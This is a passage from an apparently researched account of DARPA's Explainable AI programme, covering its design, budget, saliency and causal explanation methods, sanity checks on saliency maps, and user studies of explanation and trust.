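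This made the experiments simpler, because results from about ten teams working on different methods would have been hard to compare if each team had also adjusted its explanations to each user. DARPA instead proposed letting users ask for detail, so that an experienced analyst could stop after one line while a newer colleague read on. But users have to know what to ask. For that reason, GUIDON, a tutoring program of the 1970s, had kept its own estimate of what each student knew. The call required designers to consider the user's mental model of the system, but they could assume that all users believed much the same about it.

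In 2019 Gunning described this person differently, telling TechTalks that the programme was for "the lay user, the person who's not a machine learning expert". Most of the people in the first year's experiments were Mechanical Turk workers or college students, and teams picked problems that required little specialist knowledge. A student and an intelligence analyst may know equally little about neural networks, but the analyst knows enough about lorries to notice when an explanation makes no sense, or when the software has overlooked an innocent reason for stopping beside a base. She might learn nothing new from an explanation that helps the student, or see through one that fools the student.

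DARPA also limited research on trust to "how explanations create trust" and ruled "the general problem of human-machine trust" out of scope. This excluded much of what the Defense Science Board had recommended in 2012 for building operators' trust, including training and better testing. An analyst may rely on software mainly because it has been right for six months, and the programme was not designed to test whether explanations affect trust more or less than such a track record does.

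In its answers, DARPA also said that systems should convey their uncertainty, which the call had not required, to give users a better sense of the systems' strengths and weaknesses. The 0.93 beside the cat could therefore be useful if the user also learned what it meant.

### What the programme would cost

DARPA did not announce a total. Multiplying the number of teams and the yearly funding per team in Gunning's slides by the programme's four years gives a range:

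- lowest: 8 × $0.8 million × 4 = $25.6 million
- highest: 12 × $2 million × 4 = $96 million

These calculated figures are not a budget. They leave out the psychology team and the government evaluator, and Gunning wrote in the call that funding would depend on the quality of the proposals and the money available.

The awards seem to have been towards the top of the range. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, or about $2 million a year. In its February 2018 budget book, DARPA listed $11.1 million for XAI in the 2017 financial year and $18.4 million in 2018, and requested $22 million for 2019. These sums total about $51.5 million by September 2019, when the programme still had some twenty months to run.

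### People and problems outside the call

The call defines no role for the people affected by a decision. The driver whom the software flagged for his three stops would appear in its data, but he is not a user, so nobody had to consider what he should be told. DARPA came closest to considering such people when an applicant asked about using social media data. It agreed, as long as researchers were "careful to not invade anyone's privacy". By November 2017 Gunning had added medicine, finance and law to the fields that needed explainable AI, but his diagram still showed a "user with a task", which in a bank means the loan officer, not the person applying for the loan.

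Some later writers have blurred this distinction. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, wrote that the EU's work on a right to explanation had partly inspired the idea of AI that explains itself to end users. Robert Hoffman and Shane Mueller had both worked on the psychology of explanation for DARPA, so their view carries some weight. But the European right belongs to the person a decision affects, and Gunning mentioned neither that person nor European law in the technical part of the call.

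An accident investigator would have found parts of the programme useful. Both she and the operator in an after-action review look back at what a vehicle did, but the operator mainly wants to know what to do with it next, while the investigator has to establish what happened with evidence that other people will accept. If a drone has hit a radio mast, she needs a record that was made at the time and protected against later changes, so that she can compare it with the drone's own explanation. Two months before the call, the Defense Science Board had asked for machines to keep an auditable record of their reasoning. DARPA did not require one, and an explanation could score well on all five measures without being reliable evidence.

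Gunning was content to leave out engineers because, he told TechTalks, new tools for visualising networks were already helping them. The needs of engineers and analysts did overlap, since a method that matches units in a network to concepts is at least as useful to an engineer as to an analyst. But an analyst has to judge the one item the system has flagged, while an engineer auditing the model has to search many thousands of cases for a fault that no user has noticed yet. When DARPA justified the programme in its 2018 budget book, it said that developers and senior leaders, as well as users, needed confidence in AI, but it still described the explanations as being for end users.

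Hoffman and colleagues later interviewed a wider group, 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, about what they wanted. They wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and they wanted access to engineers and vendors they trusted. Some had to explain the system to somebody else. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The group was small, and everyone in it had a postgraduate degree and years of experience, so the interviews show little about what a refused applicant would want. They are evidence against designing for one average user, because people with similar jobs needed different things when their responsibilities differed, and one person often had several roles. *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, a 2025 paper on explanation design, starts from a similar principle, that explanations are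 "always for someone, about something".

DARPA did not ask for proof that a system was safe. Suppose a drone must never fly below 50 metres. Its operator could review a hundred flights, understand every turn and correctly predict the next ten, and the drone could still drop below 50 metres in a kind of wind it had never flown in. A proof of safety would have to cover every wind within stated limits, using a mathematical description of the drone and its surroundings. It would hold only as far as that description was accurate, and it would not explain why the drone had turned back on a particular flight.

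DARPA gave this problem to another programme, Assured Autonomy, which it described in the 2018 budget book as "an outgrowth" of XAI. The new programme was to "guarantee safety properties in uncertain environments" for vehicles that learn. DARPA requested $18 million for the programme in 2019, compared with $22 million for XAI.

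## The explanation methods the DARPA teams built, 2017 to 2021

When the programme started in May 2017, eleven teams set out to build explainable systems and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. Universities led seven of the eleven, and companies and research institutes led the other four. Gunning and Aha divide them by the kind of problem they chose:

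| Problem area | Lead organisations |
|---|---|
| Data analysis and autonomy | University of California, Berkeley; Charles River Analytics; University of California, Los Angeles |
| Autonomy only | Oregon State University; Palo Alto Research Center (PARC); Carnegie Mellon University |
| Data analysis only | SRI International; Raytheon BBN; University of Texas at Dallas; Texas A&M University; Rutgers University |

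The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the psychology team, which also helped the Naval Research Laboratory draw up its template for experiments. The team believed that a user who wants to know when to doubt a system has to explore it, especially the borderline cases and the ways people can fool a neural network.

The eleven systems had little in common. Texas A&M trained simple models to imitate deep networks. PARC's interface divided a simulated drone's flight into segments that it could explain one at a time. Oregon State built a strategy game and studied how people made sense of the program that played it. Some of the teams' methods were older than DARPA's programme, so DARPA did not fund everything later associated with the programme.

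### Grad-CAM

Seven months before the teams started work, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) described a way of making saliency maps. The researchers were at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech later joined Raytheon BBN's team, which made Grad-CAM part of its system. Two of the method's developers, Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh, received a DARPA XAI grant that helped to fund an extended version of the work, though the programme had not funded the original method.

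Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images at the time. Such a network passes many small pattern detectors across the picture. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the detector responded in each area. In the network's last convolutional layer, the grid may be only 14 by 14, but the detectors respond to fairly complex things, such as parts of an animal. Grad-CAM combines all the grids from this layer into one map for a chosen label.

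Suppose a photograph shows a cat at the top left and a dog at the bottom right. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the last layer has only two detectors, one for pointed ears and one for floppy ears, with four squares each. An engineer who wants to explain the label "cat" takes four steps:

1. She calculates how much the cat score would change if the number in each square rose slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. For pointed ears they are 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, and for floppy ears −0.2, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.8.
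2. She averages the gradients for each detector, which gives pointed ears a weight of 0.5 and floppy ears a weight of −0.5.
3. She multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the two grids together.
4. She replaces any negative total with zero, because it counts against "cat".

| Square | Pointed ears | Floppy ears | Weighted total | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
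| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

In symbols, the weight of detector k and the value of the map at square (i, j) are:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the score for the label, Aₖ is the detector's grid and Z is the number of squares in it. When the map is stretched over the photograph, it is brightest on the cat and blank on the dog. If the engineer asked about "dog" instead, she would use the gradients of the dog score and get a different map.

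Selvaraju and colleagues used the method to find that a model they had trained on search-engine pictures to tell doctors from nurses had learned a gender stereotype. The maps showed that the model relied on people's faces and hairstyles. After they balanced the pictures by gender and trained a new model, the maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves instead.

A 14-by-14 map is too coarse to show a cat's stripes, so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied it by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that produces sharp detail. They called the result Guided Grad-CAM. In one of their experiments with crowd workers, each picture contained two objects, and workers had to name the one the map was made to explain. They were right 61 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation alone, compared with the 50 per cent expected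 from guessing.

They also compared the maps with a cruder test, covering patches of the picture and measuring how far the model's score fell. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, agreement was 0.26 for the new Guided Grad-CAM maps and 0.17 for the older Guided Backpropagation maps. The new maps reflected the model's behaviour better, but still only weakly.

### RISE

Computing Grad-CAM requires access to a network's internals. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) works without that access by hiding random parts of a picture and recording how the model's output changes. The three researchers worked at Boston University, part of Berkeley's team, and the paper acknowledges partial funding from DARPA's XAI programme.

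To make a mask, RISE lays a grid of seven squares by seven over the picture and keeps or blacks out each square at random, with equal chances. It softens the edges and shifts the grid slightly, because sharp outlines could themselves affect the model. It then runs the model on the masked picture. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. The importance of a point is the model's average output over the masks that left the point visible:

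importance(x) ≈ Σ f(picture × maskᵢ) × maskᵢ(x) / (N × average mask value)

Here f is the model's output for the label, and N is the number of masks. maskᵢ(x) is 1 where the mask shows the point, 0 where it hides the point, and between 0 and 1 at the mask's softened edges.

Suppose a picture has a cat in the left half and a sofa in the right. The model's output for "cat" is 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.8 for the cat's half alone, 0.1 for the sofa's half alone and 0 when both are hidden. If these four masks are equally common, the cat's half scores (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and the sofa's half scores (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The sofa's score is that high only because half the masks that show it also show the cat. Readers of the map should therefore look at the differences between areas, not the values themselves.

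In one published example, a model identified both sheep and a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" centred on the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few black sheep in training. An analyst who saw that map would understand the mistake and might expect it to happen again.

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed a way to check whether a map is true of the model, which none of the five measures in DARPA's 2016 call did. Researchers had often compared maps with boxes that people had drawn around objects. But a model may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, and a map that marks the road would then be correct and still score badly. Their deletion test instead removes the points that the map rates as most important, a few at a time, and tracks the model's output. If the map is right, the output should collapse early. The insertion test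 starts from a blurred picture and restores the points in the same order, so the output should rise early. For a network called ResNet50, the results were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

The comparison slightly favours RISE, which used 8,000 samples per picture to LIME's 1,000. The tests also require running the model on pictures unlike any in its training data. Petsiuk and colleagues pointed out that the model might classify an oval patch restored to a plain background as a balloon.

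RISE is slow because it has to run the model many extra times, and some of its maps contain background noise, as Petsiuk and colleagues showed in a set of failure cases. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detection, nevertheless presents RISE as suitable for any vision model and calls its maps "noise-free".

### Network Dissection

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. If the map highlights the front of a bicycle, the network may have responded to the wheel, the handlebars or the colour of the paint. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tried to name what individual units in a network respond to.

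They used a collection of images with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked point by point. For each unit, the method has four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record how strongly the unit responds in each place.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds in only 0.5 per cent of places, and mark those places.
3. Compare the marked area with the area that each concept covers.
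4. Name the unit after the concept with the greatest overlap, provided the overlap is above 0.04.

The overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a unit marks 1,000 points and lamps cover 1,500, with 500 points in common, the total is 2,000 points and the overlap is 0.25. The threshold of 0.04 is much lower. If lamps covered 1,600 points, a unit would reach it with only 100 of its 1,000 points on lamps. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of named units but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

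They checked the names on a network that had learned to recognise places. In its last convolutional layer, people agreed on a meaning for 194 of the 256 units. For these, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names, compared with 91 per cent of names that people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic names, partly because the image collection had too few words for simple patterns. Some disagreements were close calls, such as a unit that the method named "chequered" and people named "windows".

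With more than a thousand concepts available, almost any unit might match one by luck. Bau and colleagues tested this by mixing the outputs of the 256 units into 256 new combinations. The mixing lost no information, so a network using the combinations could be as accurate as the original. If the matches were luck, the combinations should have matched about as many concepts as the original units did, but they matched 80 per cent fewer. Training had apparently led some single units to respond to one recognisable thing, even though much of the information in a network is spread across many units.

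The method cannot find a concept that is missing from the image collection. It also measures what a unit responds to, not how the unit affects the network's output. A unit could respond to lamps and have almost no effect on whether the network classifies a room as a bedroom.

The acknowledgements show that DARPA's programme became involved between April and November 2017. In April, Bau and colleagues at MIT thanked the National Science Foundation, a Defense Department fellowship, Google and Amazon, among others, but not the XAI programme. By November, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up, credited the programme and gave a contract number. MIT was part of Raytheon BBN's team, which wanted to turn named units into sentences for users. Gunning and Aha give the example of a system that calls an object a bicycle "because it has two wheels and handlebars".

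### Bayesian teaching and collapsed lungs

Rutgers treated explanation as a kind of teaching. A teacher who wants a class to understand what a mammal is might show them a bat and a whale as well as a dog. In the same way, Bayesian teaching searches a model's training data for a few examples from which a learner would reach the model's own conclusion. The rule is:

P(examples | conclusion) = P(conclusion | examples) × P(examples) / total

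P(conclusion | examples) is the probability that a learner who sees these examples will reach the conclusion. P(examples) represents any preference set in advance, such as one for small sets. The total is the sum of the product of these two terms over all possible sets, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If there are three equally acceptable sets, P(examples) is the same for each and cancels. If a learner would reach the conclusion with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 from these sets, dividing each number by their sum, 1.5, gives the sets probabilities of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07.

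Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) used this in *Explainable AI for medical imaging* to explain a network that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. In his July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek presented the project as a collaboration between the Rutgers XAI team and GE Healthcare, and noted that a collapsed lung is a common battlefield injury.

For each X-ray, the program drew 10,000 random sets of four training images. Each set contained one collapsed lung the AI had found, one it had missed, one healthy lung it had correctly cleared and one it had wrongly flagged. The "learner" was a copy of the AI whose final decision rule was trained on only those four images. The program picked a set that led this copy to the AI's verdict with near certainty. The method relied on the assumption that examples that taught the copy would also teach a doctor.

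Seven radiology trainees and a medical student took part. In each of eight cases, they diagnosed an X-ray, studied the four examples, saw a saliency map of the original X-ray and then predicted the AI's diagnosis. On average they predicted six correctly, and nobody scored below five. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was wrong in half of them. A perfect diagnostician who assumed that the AI's diagnosis always matched her own would have scored four, so the participants had learned something about the AI.

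It is less clear how participants learned to predict the AI's decisions. The saliency map in this study was the AI's point-by-point estimate of where the lung had collapsed, and the AI made its decision by applying thresholds to that estimate. Participants could have predicted the decision without the examples, by checking whether the map had a large bright area. The study had no comparison group that predicted the AI's decisions without explanations. Turek reported that the radiologists predicted the algorithm's decisions better than they diagnosed the condition, but they had made their diagnoses before they saw the map.

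In another test, participants saw the AI's verdict and decided whether to certify the AI for similar images. They certified it more often when its verdict was right than when it was wrong, which Folke and colleagues took as a sign of appropriate trust. But the participants could also read the X-rays themselves. Every version of the test included a saliency map, and one also included examples, so the test could show what the examples added to the map but not how well a doctor would have judged the AI without either.

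### Charles River's causal experiments

Charles River Analytics ran experiments on a trained model to find what caused its outputs. According to Gunning and Aha, users of its system, CAMEL, first name some concepts that matter in their field. CAMEL looks for how the model represents each concept internally, then reruns the model with the concept included or removed. It uses the results to build a causal model that gives each concept's effect on the output as a probability. Finally, it turns the most important effects into a story the user can explore.

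The team demonstrated the method on a network that detects pedestrians. In an example with invented numbers, the network gives a figure on a pavement a 0.9 chance of being a pedestrian. Removing "legs" lowers the output to 0.4, while removing "head" lowers it only to 0.85. A user would learn that the network relies mainly on legs, and might worry that it would miss people whose legs are hidden behind parked cars. Network Dissection could have found a unit that responds to legs, but could not have measured how much the output depended on it.

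Lewis Johnson's Debrief had used the same logic on simulated pilots in the 1990s. Johnson could remove a fact from a pilot's situation because his program stored each fact separately. A neural network doesn't store "legs" as a separate item, so CAMEL has to find what represents legs in the network before it can experiment. If it finds the wrong thing, or removes part of something else as well, the experiment will precisely measure the effect of something other than legs alone. The method also depends on the user to think of the right concepts. A user who asked only about legs and heads would not discover that the network relied on pavements.

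Charles River also applied CAMEL to a program that plays Amidar, an Atari game, and planned to move on to StarCraft II, a much more complicated strategy game. Charles River was one of three teams that tried to use the same approach for both of DARPA's problem areas.

### A car that gives reasons and takes advice

Berkeley's team worked on self-driving cars, using recordings of real driving and a simulator called CARLA. It aimed for explanations in words as well as pictures. A car might report that it is slowing down because the light ahead has turned red. Gunning and Aha describe two ways of choosing what to tell the user. A "reflexive" explanation comes straight from the model, regardless of the user. A "rational" one depends on an estimate of what the user already believes, so the car might mention a cyclist whom the passenger has probably not seen. Berkeley was aiming for more than the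 programme required here, since DARPA had told applicants that they did not need to adapt explanations to users' levels of expertise.

Later the team let people give the car advice. Turek describes an advisable system as the counterpart of an explainable one, because it takes in explanations from people and changes its behaviour. For example, a passenger who learns that the car slows down only for pedestrians already in the road might tell it to slow down for people waiting at a crossing too. Such advice can supply knowledge missing from the training data. It also lets users correct errors, a feature the 2016 call had made optional.

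Turek reported that advice made the simulated driving safer and increased users' trust well beyond what explanations achieved alone, but his slides give no figures. They also refer to trust rather than appropriate trust. People may trust a car more because it follows their instructions, even if the instructions are bad.

### Guided Zoom and other tools for engineers

Explanation methods also made some classifiers more accurate. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) builds on the fact that a network's second or third prediction is often correct. Its network for identifying dog breeds ranked the correct breed first in 86.9 per cent of photographs and among the top five in 98.9 per cent.

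Guided Zoom checks the evidence for each of an image-classifying network's top predictions. If those predictions are two species of small yellow bird, a saliency method finds the patch of the photograph that best supports each species. A second network, trained only on patches from photographs that the first network classified correctly, checks whether each patch resembles the usual evidence for that species. The program then blacks out the patch and finds the next best one, until it has three for each species. On a bird, these might be the head, the tail and a wing. The final answer comes from a weighted sum in which the original network's output has a weight of 0.4 and the three patches have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

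Turek gave these results for three collections of photographs, using the same original network:

| Photographs | Accuracy before | Accuracy with Guided Zoom | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

The gain was smaller when the original network was better, with Guided Zoom raising the accuracy of a more advanced bird classifier from 86.5 to 87.7 per cent. Some of the improvement may come simply from adding a second network that processes close-ups. Turek credited the technique to Berkeley, although the lead researchers were at Boston University and the Italian Institute of Technology.

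Guided Zoom passes saliency maps from one program to another without showing them to the user, who gets a better label but no more reason to believe it than before. This could still help an analyst with a hundred false alarms more than an explanation would, because a more accurate classifier might raise fewer of them.

Carnegie Mellon's tool for finding sabotaged models also served specialists. An attacker who tampers with training data can plant a hidden trigger, such as a small coloured patch, that makes a model mislabel any picture containing it. The tool generates altered pictures that contain clues to what the trigger looks like. An engineer picks out a suspicious patch, adds it to other pictures and checks whether the labels change. Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. The team also found that an approximate copy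 of the trigger was enough to fool a model, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a sabotaged model. DARPA had designed the programme for end users, but some of its most concrete results were useful mainly to developers.

### Scrambling the weights

In October 2018, while the teams were running their first evaluations, researchers at Google and Berkeley published evidence that some saliency maps depend little on the model they are meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map, and they did this in two ways.

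They first took a trained network and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. After each step they made a new map of the same picture and compared it with the original. For the largest network, it took 17 steps to replace all the trained weights.

They also shuffled the labels on a set of training pictures, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network on them. The network memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels but could only guess on new pictures. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

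| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient (how much the output changes when each point changes slightly) | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Gradient × input; Integrated Gradients | Mixed: the numbers changed, but the picture stayed recognisable |
| Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed |

The results were mixed because both methods multiply gradients by the picture, so the outline of a bird remains visible even when the gradients are random. Random gradients change which points count for the label and which count against it, but a person looking at the map may not notice. Adebayo and colleagues made the same point with an edge detector, standard software that traces outlines without a trained model. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. Viewers who see the outline of a wing can easily fill in the rest of the explanation themselves.

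The failure of Guided Grad-CAM casts doubt on the experiments that had supported it. Selvaraju and colleagues had shown crowd workers maps from two networks that gave the same correct answer, and the workers rated the more accurate network as more reliable. But the two networks' layers were also arranged differently. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a map that doesn't depend on what a network has learned may still reflect how the network's layers are arranged. The workers may have been responding at least partly to that difference.

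Plain Grad-CAM did better, though not perfectly. On one measure of visual similarity, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the methods that failed, perhaps because coarse maps of the same picture tend to look alike. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing, and notes that the numerical measures sometimes disagreed with the visual impression.

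Adebayo and colleagues did not test RISE. It would probably pass, because it relies entirely on the model's outputs, which change when the weights do. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing as a minimum that even the most naive method should meet. A method that fails cannot be explaining what the network learned, but it is possible to pass and still mark the wrong part of the picture.

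Researchers were still using the test in 2025, when *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied it to HiT, a new image classifier that produces its own saliency maps. The paper found that the maps changed greatly as the weights became random. This result supports HiT's maps, but not the methods that failed the test in 2018.

An analyst or vehicle operator cannot run this kind of test because she has neither the model's weights nor the technical training. She sees only a picture with a bright patch on it, and a map that fails the test may look sharper and more convincing than one that passes, so someone else has to check the method before it reaches her.

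### The software toolkit

DARPA's promised software library became the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). Under Gunning and Aha's schedule, the teams were to deliver their libraries and toolkits in the last months of the programme, and the Naval Research Laboratory was to accept them while it analysed the final evaluation.

The schedule ends in May 2021 and includes no maintenance period. Neither Gunning and Aha nor Turek named an organisation that would maintain the software after the programme's funding ended. Research code depends on other software that keeps changing, so it can stop running within a few years if nobody updates it.

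Some of the methods are easier than others to rebuild without the original code. An engineer could rewrite Grad-CAM or RISE in an afternoon from the published formulas. CAMEL would be much harder to rebuild because it combines a search for concepts, a causal model and a narrative interface, and published descriptions of these parts are not enough to reconstruct the whole system.

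## What tests on people found, 2018 to 2026

DARPA's teams ran their first formal tests on people in the autumn of 2018. Researchers can show that a saliency map is worthless by scrambling the network's weights, but they need a test with users to show that an explanation helps. The programme's psychology team supplied a model of how an explanation should work, and Gunning and Aha wrote that the Naval Research Laboratory was using it to test the other teams' systems.

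In this model, the AI system gives the user a decision and an explanation. The explanation improves her mental model, or her picture of how the system works. A better mental model helps her do her task and recognise when to doubt the system. She therefore develops appropriate trust, relying on the system only where it is reliable.

### Measuring each step

Members of the psychology team, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, presented this chain as a hypothesis. It could fail at any step. An explanation might satisfy a user and leave her with a false picture of the system, or she might understand the system well and still be too rushed to use what she knew. They therefore proposed separate measures:

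| Step | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Quality of the explanation | Independent judges go through a checklist of features such as clarity and precision |
| Satisfaction | Users who have worked with the system rate statements such as "has sufficient detail" |
| Mental model | Users predict what the system will do, describe how it works or look for mistakes in a description |
| Performance | Researchers count the successes and errors of the user and the system working together |
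| Appropriate trust | Users report, several times in a session, whether they trust the system and would follow its advice |

Early evidence for the satisfaction questionnaire was weak. Eight students and junior researchers used it to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as a car's cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference but not statistically significant by the usual standard. The bad explanations were also sparse and partly false, so they should have been easy to mark down.

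The quickest way to test a user's mental model is to ask them to predict what the system will do. Hoffman and colleagues also wanted users to state their confidence and their reasons, since a prediction alone shows little about how someone reached it. Researchers can also ask users to describe the system and compare the result with an expert's description. In one example, an expert's description of cruise control contained ten concepts, including the car's speed and the rotation of the drive shaft, so a user who mentioned six of them would score 60 per cent. Hoffman and colleagues recommended using more than one method, citing research in which people ran a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding how it worked.

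They wanted to measure trust repeatedly because it changes. A sceptical user might gain justified trust from a good explanation, then see the system make a mistake no person would make and start rejecting everything it produces. A questionnaire at the end of the session would record only how much she trusted the system by then.

The psychology team, Hoffman and colleagues, did not say how good a result had to be and left the threshold to policy. They compared the problem to surgery, where a 90 per cent success rate would be miraculous for some operations and worrying for others. They also suggested that the "most powerful and direct" test was perhaps whether people were willing to adopt a system. That is a strange test of appropriate trust, especially as they conceded that many users might be content with shallow explanations.

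### Four versions of a system

DARPA had four test conditions: the new system with full, partial and no explanations, and a standard system for comparison. An invented example shows what it could learn from them. Suppose people make 70 per cent of their decisions correctly with the standard system. With the new one, they get 74 per cent right without explanations, 78 per cent with full explanations, and 78 per cent when they see the pictures but not the text. The new system then improves accuracy by four percentage points and the explanations add another four, but adding text to the pictures makes no difference.

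All four groups used an AI, so this design could not show whether people would have done better without one. If people would have got 80 per cent right on their own, every version of the system lowered their accuracy.

### What DARPA concluded from 12,700 participants

By July 2021 the programme had tested its systems on about 12,700 people, according to Turek. Some 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. Turek drew six conclusions:

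- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only if the task was difficult enough for the explanation to help.
- They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.
- Measurements could change over time.
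- Letting users give the system advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations did alone.

The slide with these conclusions omits effect sizes and the number of experiments supporting each conclusion. The only report it cites dates from May 2019 and covers the first phase. The total of 12,700 participants is also less impressive than it looks, because it combines separate experiments in which people did different tasks with different systems.

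Someone who can already do a task has little to gain from an explanation, and reading it takes time. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research on this trade-off between effort and benefit, in which people pay attention to explanations selectively, depending on how hard the task seems and what they expect to gain. Explanations that are easy to understand can then reduce over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong AI suggestions, because checking takes less effort. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that includes 20 papers on explanation, found that heatmaps sometimes helped people with complex visual tasks, but that several kinds of explanation at once increased their mental effort.

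The conclusion about time points to a limitation of the experiments themselves. After months of using a system, an analyst may have stopped reading its explanations or learned which ones to ignore, and an hour-long experiment cannot detect either change.

Two of the six conclusions, on preference and on advice, are about what users like and how much they trust, so DARPA cannot tell from either one whether it achieved appropriate trust.

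### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose software labels 100 lorry journeys as suspicious or innocent and gets 80 of them right. An analyst accepts or overrules each label. Since there are only two labels, she makes a correct decision whenever she accepts a right one or overrules a wrong one. The figures here are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
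| Her average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Right labels she accepts, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong labels she accepts, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 + 12 = 84 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The explanations raised her trust and led her to accept four more right labels, but also eight more wrong ones. Her correct decisions fell from 84 to 80, the same number the software would make without her. If the researchers had asked only whether she trusted the software and liked the explanations, they would have reported a success.

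### Oregon State's search for the best explanation

Oregon State University's team published much more detail than Turek's summary contains. It worked on the vehicle operator's problem of deciding when to let an AI act for him, using strategy games in place of vehicles. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of experiments, each prompted by disappointing results in the previous one.

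The first experiment had 124 participants, none of them trained in AI. They watched a program control a tank in the middle of a map with four quarters. At each of 14 points the program chose which quarter to attack, with the aim of getting the highest score. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did. The researchers divided them into four groups:

- One group saw no explanations.
- One saw saliency maps of what the program was focusing on.
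- One saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the program expected from each possible attack.
- One saw both the maps and the bars.

At the end of the two-hour session, participants wrote down how they thought the program made its decisions, and the researchers scored their accounts. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none. The reward bars helped with predictions more than the saliency maps did, but every group did well on some decisions and badly on others. The study found no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions.

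The people who saw both explanations could describe the program better, but nobody became measurably better at predicting it. This fits poorly with the psychology team's model, in which both tasks are supposed to measure the same mental model. An operator who can describe his vehicle well may still not know what it will do on the next mission.

Dodge and colleagues wondered whether the program was partly at fault. It had learned to choose actions without learning how the game would develop, so it may have had no coherent plan for anyone to understand. For the next experiment, they built a game from StarCraft II and a new program to play it. Before each move, this program predicted how the game would go after various choices by both players and arranged the possibilities in a branching tree. The tree was a complete record of how the program reached its decision, but it was too big to read,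 so the team designed a display that let users explore part of it.

Eleven of the 22 students saw explanations from the program that looked ahead, and the other eleven used almost the same display for a program that did not. The researchers counted comments about a program's reasoning that drew on an explanation. Ten students in the first group made 48 such comments, and five in the second made 20. The difference is encouraging, but a tree of future moves also gives people more to talk about, and the count does not show whether the comments were correct.

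### After-action review

While watching the students, the team noticed that they had to work out how to study the program as well as how the program worked. The US Army had a procedure for a similar problem. Since the mid-1970s its soldiers had held after-action reviews, in which they compare what was supposed to happen on an exercise with what did happen and discuss the reasons. The Oregon State researchers adapted this for AI. A facilitator explains the task and the program's objective, and the user then repeats four steps:

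1. Say what should happen in the next few rounds.
2. Watch them and describe what happened.
3. Study the program's explanation and say why it acted as it did.
4. Say what the program should do differently.

In the earliest trial, 11 people wrote their answers on index cards. The team later ran a larger comparison, over Zoom because of the pandemic. Participants knew strategy games but not AI, and had to find ten flaws in the program's reasoning. Both groups had the same explanations, but only one followed the review procedure. That group reported an average of 13.2 problems, while the other averaged 6.3.

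People can report many problems by complaining about everything, so the researchers also calculated recall (the share of the ten flaws a participant found) and precision (the share of their reports that identified real flaws). The review group did significantly better on both. Dodge and colleagues do not say how many people took part in this comparison.

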